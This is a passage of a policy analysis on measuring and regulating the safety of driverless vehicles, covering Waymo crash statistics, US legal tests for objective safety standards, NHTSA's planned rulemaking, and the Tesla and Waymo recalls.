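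| Study | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Drivers in the same parts of five urban areas, without freeways | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death (about 85% to 99%); 82% fewer with any injury (about 79% to 85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | All drivers in four urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to police (60% to 75%); 81% fewer with injury (68% to 89%) |
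| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | The overall driving population | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, both statistically significant |

Waymo shows its intervals only on graphs, so the intervals in the top row are estimates based on its crash counts. They treat the human rate as exact. The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The 82% reduction is more certain because it is based on more crashes, about 183 against 1,024 for human drivers.

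The reductions in claims were still 86% and 90% against drivers of models from 2018 to 2021, so newer cars do not explain the difference. The largest gain is at junctions, where *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

Estimates for categories with fewer crashes are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues counted only three reportable Waymo crashes with cyclists. That made the rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later data, which cover more miles, show nine crashes that injured cyclists, against 65 expected. A regulator who wanted to protect cyclists as a separate group would have had to wait for the later data.

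### Other operators

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox vehicles that a reasonable person would have reported, but could not calculate crash rates without the mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

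Tesla reported three crashes in the first month of its robotaxi service, with a fleet of 10 to 20 cars, according to Futurism's *Wreck Less*. Even if Tesla published the mileage, three crashes would be too few to estimate the crash rate precisely, because they are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have, which made it possible to include every operator without knowing the mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human-driven vehicles hit another vehicle as often as they were hit. For automated vehicles, the ratio of hitting to being hit was only about 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, but the interval was wider (0 to 0.45).

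So other companies' vehicles may also be better at not running into the car ahead. But this method can't show how often they crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would produce the same ratio.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Streetsblog (2026), reporting the IIHS results, objected that the human driver is far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also say that beating an average that includes impaired drivers does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Calculating a crash rate for them would require that number. Britain's draft principles call for comparison with such drivers, but officials could not at present express that standard as a crash rate.

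The records of human crashes are also incomplete. About a third of human injury crashes never reach the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury crash rate upward by nearly half when comparing it with its own. This correction increases its estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. Teoh and colleagues instead read reports of 736 automated vehicle crashes and kept only the 22% they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That judgement is subjective, but both corrections, though very different, leave a large reduction.

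Waymo allows for differences between roads by weighting the human crash rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, which has a large effect. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27 for human drivers across the whole urban area. Busier streets probably explain much of the difference, but a regulator who chose 1.27 as the benchmark would set a standard more than three times as strict. The injury crash rate of Waymo's cars was still 76% below 1.27.

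For all reportable crashes in San Francisco, the reduction was only 35%, perhaps because police records of human drivers' crashes are incomplete. More than half of the crashes recorded there for human drivers involved an injury, compared with less than a third in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes went unrecorded.

Empty cars also make injury rates harder to interpret. The Waymo vehicle was empty in 31 of the company's 64 reportable driverless crashes. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of the improvement. A regulator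 using an outcome standard still has to decide whether an empty car should count as safer driving or just as fewer people at risk.

Some of the data come from the companies being judged. Jang used an AI model to analyse the operators' accounts of their crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these from the accounts. Teoh and colleagues also relied on these accounts to decide which vehicle hit the other, so their finding that Waymo runs into the car ahead 91% less often deserves some caution. However, Jang's ratio for rear-end crashes uses the recorded points of contact and supports the same conclusion.

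Waymo answers that the law requires the crash reports, NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Insurance claims are another check, because people have a financial reason to file them. But Waymo is the only source for the distance driven, and an error in that figure would affect every rate calculated from it.

Counting all crashes, whoever caused them, avoids arguments about fault, but it measures the system's own mistakes imprecisely. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious errors by other drivers.

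### Why Britain refused to set a number

Some people who responded to the British government suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or safety equal to that of the safest drivers. The Department for Transport declined to set one in its draft of June 2026, mainly because of the small size of early British fleets. It also sees no reliable benchmark, because safety varies between types of road, official statistics may miss some collisions, and some police forces have had problems recording them. And collision figures arrive too late to help the transport secretary decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

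The argument about size is convincing. A pilot of 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would cover 4 million miles in a year. At the American rate of reported injuries, human drivers would injure about three people over that distance. The pilot would therefore have to go the whole year with no injuries to show, with 95% confidence, that it had a lower injury rate than human drivers. Even a fleet that injured 80% fewer people would have only a 54% chance of doing so.

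These reasons are weaker once the vehicles are in wide use. The law already requires the transport secretary to report on their performance every year, and the reporting duties in UN Regulation No. 185 should supply some of the data. The government also set a numerical target for the roads as a whole in January 2026, to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035. A limit for automated vehicles could therefore be written to apply only after a fleet has driven a stated distance. The department has not yet decided which measures it will use to monitor the vehicles.

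### Near misses, simulation and small fleets

Regulators can get answers sooner by counting events that are more common than injuries, such as hard braking or a time to collision below some limit. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, an analyst needs about 96 events to estimate any rate to within 20%. A fleet would have to drive 125 million miles to record that many injuries at the American rate, but only 96,000 miles to record that many near misses if it had one every 1,000 miles.

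But near-miss counts are useful only if they rise and fall with injuries. The distance to the vehicle ahead did fairly well in the European Commission tests described earlier, but a measure that scored as well might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging about 20% of normal driving. Because crashes are rare, nearly all its warnings would be false alarms. The score also doesn't show whether a fleet with fewer short gaps will injure fewer people.

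Even crash counts predict injuries poorly when an automated system replaces a human driver. In the IIHS data, about 37% of human drivers' reported crashes involved an injury. If the same share applied to Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo would have had 0.47 injury crashes per million miles, but it had 0.28. The real gap may be smaller, because the severity of seven of the 64 Waymo crashes is unknown. Near misses are further removed from injuries than crashes are, so predictions based on them could be less accurate still. Near-miss counts are probably more reliable for comparing two versions of the same system on the same roads than for comparing a machine with people.

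Simulation can quickly show that a system is unsafe. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 runs of simulated traffic. It reports one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, even though the simulator gave the software perfect information about its surroundings. The conclusion would be the same even if the simulator's other drivers were twice as dangerous as real ones. But an error that size would make the simulation useless for deciding whether a good system was 20% safer or 20% more dangerous than people.

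Because deaths are rare, Waymo has used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in a driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated vehicle would have.

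Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as they learn. A small first stage limits the harm a bad system can do, but it can also fail to show that the system is bad. Over 5 million miles, human drivers would injure about four people at the American rate, and a system twice as dangerous would injure about eight. A regulator that halted the pilot at the eighth injury would wrongly stop a system as safe as human drivers about 4% of the time, and would stop the dangerous one only half the time.

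Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Average human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, and would have had a 30% chance of having none. But Waymo's reductions in crashes that deployed airbags and crashes that caused injuries were already statistically significant.

The first few million miles also matter less if the regulator starts with good evidence from elsewhere. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that analysts should ask how much road experience adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose a new system has either 0.3 or 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. After 10 million miles without a death, an assessor who began 50% sure of the lower rate should be 55% sure, and one who began 90% sure should be 92% sure. Most of the confidence in a new system therefore has to come from tests and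 the safety case.

### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would make each result less certain, and that researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' emergency braking systems together. This is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of a technology, but a regulator also needs to know whether the version now on the road is safe.

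If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes, its fleet would have about 32 such crashes in six weeks instead of 16, over about 24 million miles. Anyone who looked at those weeks separately would probably notice. But if Waymo added them to its total, the reduction compared with human drivers would only fall from 82% to 81%. An update that raised the rate by a fifth would cause about three extra crashes in six weeks, an increase that chance could easily produce. A company driving 100,000 miles a week at Waymo's usual rate would expect less than one injury crash in six weeks, so its count would be almost useless for detecting a change.

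Independent checks take even longer. Teoh and colleagues published their study of crashes through the end of 2024 in July 2026. They consider reading each report by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey says the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. The institute's researchers want NHTSA to collect mileage by month and place, and to mark one main record for each crash.

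*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses a similar problem that insurers face when a fleet moves to new roads. Credibility weighting, a standard insurance method, combines a fleet's own record with broader data and gives the record more weight as it grows. A regulator could likewise give less weight to miles driven on an earlier software version. But the right weight depends on how much the update changed, which officials would have to judge from the manufacturer's tests and documents.

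Waymo says it assesses each new version against its own safety criteria before release, and treats the crash record as a check on that process. On this view, a long safe record is evidence that the company is good at deciding when software is ready, but fairly weak evidence about any single update. If a company had released 20 updates and none had made its vehicles more dangerous, the 95% upper limit on the share of its updates that do so would be about 14%.

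## Whether a driving standard can be certified and tested under US law

A US safety standard cannot rely on crash records, because they build up only after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can face fines and a recall if they certify one wrongly, so they have to know before sale what will count as compliance. Federal law also requires each motor vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms (49 U.S.C. 30111).

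### Air bags and lorry brakes

Courts worked out what "objective" means in cases about much older technology. *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (Sixth Circuit, 1972) concerned a rule requiring cars to protect occupants in a crash without anyone fastening a belt. The carmakers said that only air bags could meet it. In one test, the car hit a fixed barrier at 30 mph while instruments measured the forces on a dummy. NHTSA acknowledged that its dummy specifications were inadequate and that differences between dummies could affect the results. It promised not to penalise a manufacturer whose car passed the company's own test but failed the agency's, if the dummies explained the difference.

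The court accepted that NHTSA could require technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected, but not that it could test it this way. It held that an objective test must give the same result whenever the conditions are the same, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on somebody's opinion. The specifications allowed a dummy to have a stiff neck or a flexible one, which could change the forces measured in its head. NHTSA had to specify the dummy properly before it could enforce the rule. (One judge, in a separate opinion in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, did not agree that the standard was invalid.)

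In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a federal standard for the distance in which lorries with air brakes must stop from 60 mph. NHTSA first proposed 217 feet and then relaxed this in stages to 293 feet. Most manufacturers said their lorries needed anti-lock systems to stop in that distance without locking the wheels, and many of these systems failed in use. One haulier spot-checked its trailers and found that 65% of the devices malfunctioned. More than a year after the standard took effect, NHTSA had done no compliance testing. The court found that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect.

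The companies also objected to the road tests because stopping distance depends on the road's grip as well as the brakes. If grip is what limits braking, a lorry that stops in 245 feet on the specified surface needs 272 feet on one with 10% less grip. The court held that manufacturers are entitled to testing criteria they can rely on with certainty. But most of the standard survived. Levin (1978) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer maker, that the court had struck down only some of the road-test requirements and procedures.

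### Four clauses for an automated vehicle

A minimum gap passes this test most easily of the clauses discussed so far. An engineer can drive a target car at 60 km/h, let the automated vehicle follow it, and record whether the distance ever falls below 26.7 metres. If the equipment is accurate to ten centimetres, a manufacturer that designs for 27 metres can be confident of passing. NHTSA would still have to specify the target car, the points to measure from and how long the gap must last, but none of these is difficult.

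NHTSA would find it harder to show that the gap meets a need for safety. *Paccar* would help, because the court relied on accident studies and common sense, without direct evidence that shorter stopping distances would prevent any particular number of crashes. But the court also said that NHTSA must make reasonably sure its rules do not make the roads more dangerous. A carmaker could argue that a long gap leads other drivers to cut in, and NHTSA would need evidence to answer this.

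The draft UN clause that the driving "shall not cause collisions" is much harder to certify. A sensor can detect contact but not who caused it, and no finite number of tests can prove that a vehicle will never cause a crash.

Some parts of the duty to "comply with traffic rules" are harder to test than others. It is easy to test whether a vehicle stops at a red light, but someone has to judge whether it has followed Nevada's rule that a driver entering a highway must yield until it is possible to proceed "with reasonable safety". Also, a federal standard sets the same minimum throughout the country, while traffic law differs between states and can change after the manufacturer has certified the vehicle.

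No instrument can measure how a vehicle compares with a "competent and careful" driver until somebody defines that driver. British examiners may be able to agree on which vehicles drive well enough, but their marks are opinions, and under *Chrysler*, compliance cannot be based on opinions.

NHTSA could replace each open clause with something narrower. The versions in this table are invented.

| Open clause | A version that a manufacturer could test | What the new version leaves out |
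|---|---|---|
| "shall not cause collisions" | At 60 km/h, the vehicle must not touch a target car 30 metres ahead that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. | Every other kind of collision |
| "shall comply with traffic rules" | The vehicle must stop before the line at a red light of stated size and brightness. | Rules that need judgement |
| "competent and careful human driver" | The vehicle must avoid every simulated cut-in that a published driver model avoids. | Errors outside the model, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian |

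A ceiling on a fleet's injury rate also fails, even though it is an exact number. A company can't measure the rate before it sells the vehicles, and chance affects the result. If two identical fleets each had an expected total of 10 injuries, one could easily have 7 and the other 13, so one might pass and the other fail. A court that objected to variation between crash-test dummies would be unlikely to accept that much variation.

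US vehicle standards are "performance-based", which means they let the manufacturer choose the equipment but fix the result it must achieve in a defined test, such as a stopping distance or the force on a crash-test dummy. A precise rule on following distance fits that form better than a general duty to be safe. Supporters of outcome standards often cite this legal tradition, but it supports fixed driving rules more, at least where the regulator wants manufacturers to certify compliance before sale.

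### The comments of February 2026

In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN text and specifically asked about conflicts with federal safety standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports both replied on 23 February that the human-driver benchmark was inadequate as written.

The Alliance objects that the draft neither defines the human baseline nor explains how to demonstrate that a vehicle matches it. It wants NHTSA to develop scenarios with measurable pass marks. Consumer Reports calls the human comparison "foundational as a general concept", but says it needs objective criteria so that manufacturers can certify compliance and NHTSA can check it. This agreement is significant because carmakers usually want a regulator to make clear when they have done enough, while consumer advocates want to be able to prove that a company has fallen short.

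The Alliance and Consumer Reports disagree about what should apply until such criteria exist. The Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which it calls "more workable and legally defensible". But "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than "competent and careful". Consumer Reports points out that in American law, decisions about unreasonable risk mostly arise when NHTSA investigates a defect or a breach of a standard. Investigators can apply the phrase in those cases because they have a particular fault to judge. It gives manufacturers much less guidance before sale, when nobody knows what the faults are.

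The Alliance argues convincingly that NHTSA cannot simply import state traffic laws that require judgement into a federal standard. Its other objection, that maintaining different software for every jurisdiction is impracticable, is weaker, because an automated vehicle already has to obey the local speed limit and the local rules on turning at a red light. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing (Fischer, 2026), reports that the US Department of Transportation is working on machine-readable traffic rules. These should make it easier for a vehicle to look up local differences, although they won't settle what "reasonable safety" means.

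The Alliance says a safety standard cannot require a safety case, because a standard must concern the vehicle's performance and a safety case is a document. It suggests putting any duty to prepare one in NHTSA's ordinary regulations on reporting and record-keeping. NHTSA could then audit the documents, but the Alliance says the agency has no statutory authority to make a manufacturer wait for approval. Consumer Reports would accept a safety case only in addition to the federal standards.

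Consumer Reports also cites its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, in which 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test is closer to a workable standard than the UN clause, because testers can measure on a track when a vehicle responds to an object. Someone would still have to choose the human response time to compare it with.

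### NHTSA's planned standard

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would begin work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. The agency expects the work to lead to one or more federal safety standards, with tests that manufacturers can use to make sure their vehicles comply (*AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, 2026).

The Office of Management and Budget lists the project in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM99, "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment". NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", or things an automated vehicle must be able to do, which might include stopping for a school bus. It plans to assess them with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests, and to find measures that predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each competency. NHTSA would therefore regulate behaviour and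 use outcomes to check whether it had chosen the right behaviour. For example, it would need to change the school bus test if vehicles that passed it still hit children near buses.

In February, the Alliance criticised the UN draft's "behavioral competency" concept for having no clear method of measurement and no definition of a pass. NHTSA can meet that objection by setting a pass mark for each competency, but the list of tests may then become long. Driving past a school bus, through roadworks and around a fire engine each need at least one test, and probably several.

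The rulemaking push became more public in July, when Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) carried an interview with NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison. Waymo vehicles had by then driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison said a manufacturer should "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", which is close to the principle in *Paccar*. Officials hope to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

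That date is ambitious. The agenda scheduled an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for ideas before it drafts a rule, for October 2026. In early September the Department of Transportation's national strategy still described the notice as in development, according to Fischer, and NHTSA does not appear to have published it since. NHTSA would then have to propose a rule, take more comments and issue a final rule. The lorry brake standard took more than seven years from its first announcement in 1967 to its first effective date in 1975, and NHTSA was still amending it after that.

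NHTSA's earlier advance notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), sought comments on how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving, but no performance standard followed. *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, an NHTSA press release from summer 2026, describes a $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the new standards. The consortium will run for three years, so its last results may arrive after Morrison's deadline.

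### Conditions on exempt vehicles

NHTSA can impose conditions on some vehicles without writing a standard. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet existing standards, in which case its manufacturer needs an exemption to sell it or put it into commercial service. Zoox, which makes such a robotaxi, has an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years. NHTSA now attaches an "operational authorization" to these exemptions that specifies where and how the vehicles may run. The agency can change the authorization as the system improves or problems appear.

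NHTSA can set conditions when it exempts a vehicle from a safety standard, which gives it something like the power of a type-approval authority, including the freedom to judge each system individually. But only vehicles that don't meet an existing standard need an exemption, so an ordinary car with an automated driving system and a steering wheel doesn't need one. NHTSA is also rewriting the old standards so that vehicles without manual controls can meet them, and it says that individual exemptions may then no longer be necessary. If it finishes that work before the competency standard, it will lose its best way of setting conditions on driving before it has a replacement.

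### Congress and the states

Congress could avoid the argument about whether a document can be a performance standard by changing the statute. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the bill would also override state or local rules that prohibit automated passenger vehicles. The center thought such legislation unlikely to pass in this Congress, partly because members facing midterm elections had little to gain from a vote on jobs and state powers. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

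States could lose some power even without a new law. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, existing law lets a state keep its own standard for that aspect only if the two are identical. The national strategy would leave licensing and traffic law to the states. But when a vehicle drives itself, stopping for a school bus is both vehicle performance and obedience to traffic law. If the federal test required a vehicle to stop five metres from the bus and a state required ten, a court might have to decide whether the state's rule was a vehicle performance standard or a traffic law.

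The agenda entry for the planned standard describes a "patchwork of State laws" as a problem but lists no level of government as affected. That may be correct for a request for comments, but it would be hard to defend for the final standard. Consumer Reports wants states and cities to keep their powers over automated vehicles, and wants any federal reporting rules to set a minimum level of transparency, not a maximum. In the survey it cites, 52% of adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how these vehicles operate, and 21% did not.

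### Tuning to a known test

A manufacturer can be certain of passing only if it knows the test, but then it can also tune the vehicle to pass. This need not involve cheating, because engineers have limited time and a company will spend more of it on the situations that decide whether it can sell the vehicle. Software that learns from examples makes tuning easier, because engineers can train it on thousands of simulated copies of the official test.

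Suppose an automated driving system fails in 10% of its encounters with school buses. NHTSA publishes 20 test situations. The manufacturer finds that its system fails two of them and corrects the software for those two. The vehicle will now pass the test every time, although it may still fail in almost 10% of other encounters.

As with emergency braking, software that passes one test may fail a similar one. A vehicle that has learned to stop for a yellow bus parked straight ahead in daylight might not stop for one that is at an angle and half hidden by a van.

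### Whether random tests are repeatable

NHTSA could keep the exact test secret and choose it at random. If it drew 20 new encounters, a system that handles 90% of them correctly on average would have only a 12% chance of handling all 20 correctly (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so the agency would probably see it fail.

But random tests can also fail a good system. A system that fails in only one encounter in 1,000 would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 random tests. Two identical vehicles could get different results, and the manufacturer couldn't know in advance whether its own would pass. A standard that required only that a vehicle pass whatever tests NHTSA drew would probably have the same defect as the dummy in *Chrysler*.

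A better standard would require the vehicle to pass throughout a published range of conditions, as the UN rule on emergency braking for lorries does, and let NHTSA choose a few points to check. US law already allows this. Under the agency's general definitions (49 CFR 571.4), a requirement that applies at "any" value in a range normally covers all the values, and NHTSA may select any one of them for testing. Every vehicle must therefore meet the same requirement, even though NHTSA chooses the test conditions at random. A system that fails once in 1,000 encounters does not comply, even if it passes the tests NHTSA runs. Each test is also repeatable, because an engineer can record the conditions and set them up again.

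The cause of any remaining variation in test results matters. In *Chrysler*, the measuring instrument varied. But if the same bus, tested in the same place and light, stops one day and collides the next, the vehicle itself may be inconsistent, which the test should reveal. To show that the vehicle is the cause, NHTSA would have to control the test conditions closely, and outdoors even the angle of the sun could affect a camera.

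A manufacturer would have difficulty checking the whole range of conditions before it certifies a vehicle. If the school bus test used 20 values each for the approach speed, the bus's distance, its angle, the light and the traffic in between, there would be 3.2 million combinations, and testing only the hardest few would not be enough for software. A manufacturer could argue in court that perfection in 3.2 million situations is not practicable. NHTSA might respond by narrowing the range, or by allowing light contact at low speed in the hardest cases.

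Simulation could cover every combination, but the simulator would become the measuring instrument, and NHTSA would have to specify it as carefully as it specifies crash-test dummies. If one company's simulated drivers brake gently and another's brake hard, the same driving system could pass in one simulator and fail in the other. A shared simulator would solve this, but every manufacturer could then tune its software to that simulator. Such tuning is less worrying when the test is very large, because software tuned to 3.2 million varied encounters with school buses would have to handle most school buses well.

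A published range still leaves out whatever its drafters did not think of, and no track or simulator test can rule out software that detects the test and behaves differently elsewhere. NHTSA can find either problem only by comparing test results with how the vehicles drive on public roads.

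## Enforcing driving behaviour after vehicles are on the road

NHTSA has no standard yet for how an ADS must drive, but it can already use its recall power to change how vehicles behave in traffic. A manufacturer must recall a vehicle that breaches a federal safety standard or has a safety-related defect. Without a driving standard, the agency has to rely on showing a defect. In two cases against General Motors in the 1970s, a federal appeals court required the government to show more than a negligible number of failures in ordinary use, and an unreasonable risk to safety. Companies usually agree to a recall before a dispute reaches court, so the agency rarely has to prove that a way of driving is a defect.

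### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through stop signs. The software was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), which a human driver has to supervise, so it is not an ADS despite its name. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be travelling at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) towards a junction where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The system had to have a good view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

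This was a deliberate design, and many human drivers do the same. NHTSA discussed it with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla named no federal standard that the cars had breached. *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners, gave the legal ground as a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety". But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues" with the function, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function in the 15 months since its release.

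The rolling stop was a separate function, so Tesla could end it by switching it off with a software update. Tesla said the function would stay off in later versions. A recall listing, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), gives the completion rate as 100%.

An outcome standard might have allowed the rolling stop. At 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops within 1.8 metres, so the danger at an empty junction is small. But the system only had to detect nobody at the junction before rolling through, and it could miss someone. A full stop gives it more time to notice them. NHTSA never had to prove that a full stop was safer. The recall in effect required Tesla's software to stop completely at stop signs, a fixed driving rule that no federal standard contained.

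### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and showing its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a single media report. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had very likely been other incidents.

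The cause was a conflict between two sensible aims, waiting for school buses and not blocking them. Waymo had designed its system to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system could classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and drive on to clear the way.

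Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and corrected the software in all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The new version no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall after the repair, on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. As with Tesla, the legal ground for the recall was a safety defect, not a breach of a federal standard. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

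Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five more incidents after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes another in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Correcting the software's priorities could not prevent the assistant's error.

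In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has further improved the vehicles' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

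The software fix may have reduced the rate of Waymo's school bus incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period afterwards may include most of a school year, and Waymo's weekly mileage has roughly doubled. If NHTSA had found ten incidents in the nine weeks and eleven in the next 30 school weeks, the weekly number would have fallen by two-thirds. These figures are invented because the agency treats its real totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The recall still failed in its purpose, which was to end the behaviour.

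### Interference with emergency services

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about vehicles it had documented driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The wording suggests that NHTSA might treat the problem as a defect even if no part had failed.

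In its letter, NHTSA demanded solutions but did not define what would be adequate. It set no minimum distance from a fire engine and no time limit for a vehicle to move away. Carrier Management (2026) notes that NHTSA also did not identify the incidents or the companies. The agency promised to meet with developers by the end of July and said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

So far the public result has been mostly guidance. On 30 July NHTSA invited comments on updating its voluntary guidance, including on emergency responders (Fischer, *Green Lights and Red Flags*, 2026). The agency does not appear to have published what the developers proposed. In September NACTO, an association of city transport officials, was still asking for a framework that met first responders' needs (*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities*, 2026).

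A bill from the California congressman Kevin Mullin would replace the general demand with exact duties. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and comply within two minutes with an order to keep vehicles out of an area. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum performance standards for supporting emergency work, and could seek civil penalties for breaches. The two deadlines would be much easier to enforce than the letter, because call records and vehicle positions would show whether a company had complied. But a two-minute deadline doesn't help an ambulance already stuck behind a vehicle, so the minimum standards would still have to cover how the vehicles drive.

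### Who gets the ticket

A police officer who stops a driverless car has no driver to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could only report the error to the company.

States differ on who is responsible when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator under traffic law, so the company is responsible. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles. If each had led to the $300 ticket that Bot Mutiny mentions, the total would have been $5,700, which would matter to most drivers but hardly to Waymo. The documented violations were more useful as dated evidence that the same error kept happening.

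California has built a system around that kind of evidence. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The notice carries no fine. The manufacturer must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits required to test and deploy these vehicles. The department can then investigate, restrict the fleet or suspend the permit.

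The department also rewrote its permit rules in April 2026. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the changes cover data reporting, emergency response and plans for dealing with first responders, and also open the state's roads to automated lorries. (The Teamsters union has sued over the lorries.)

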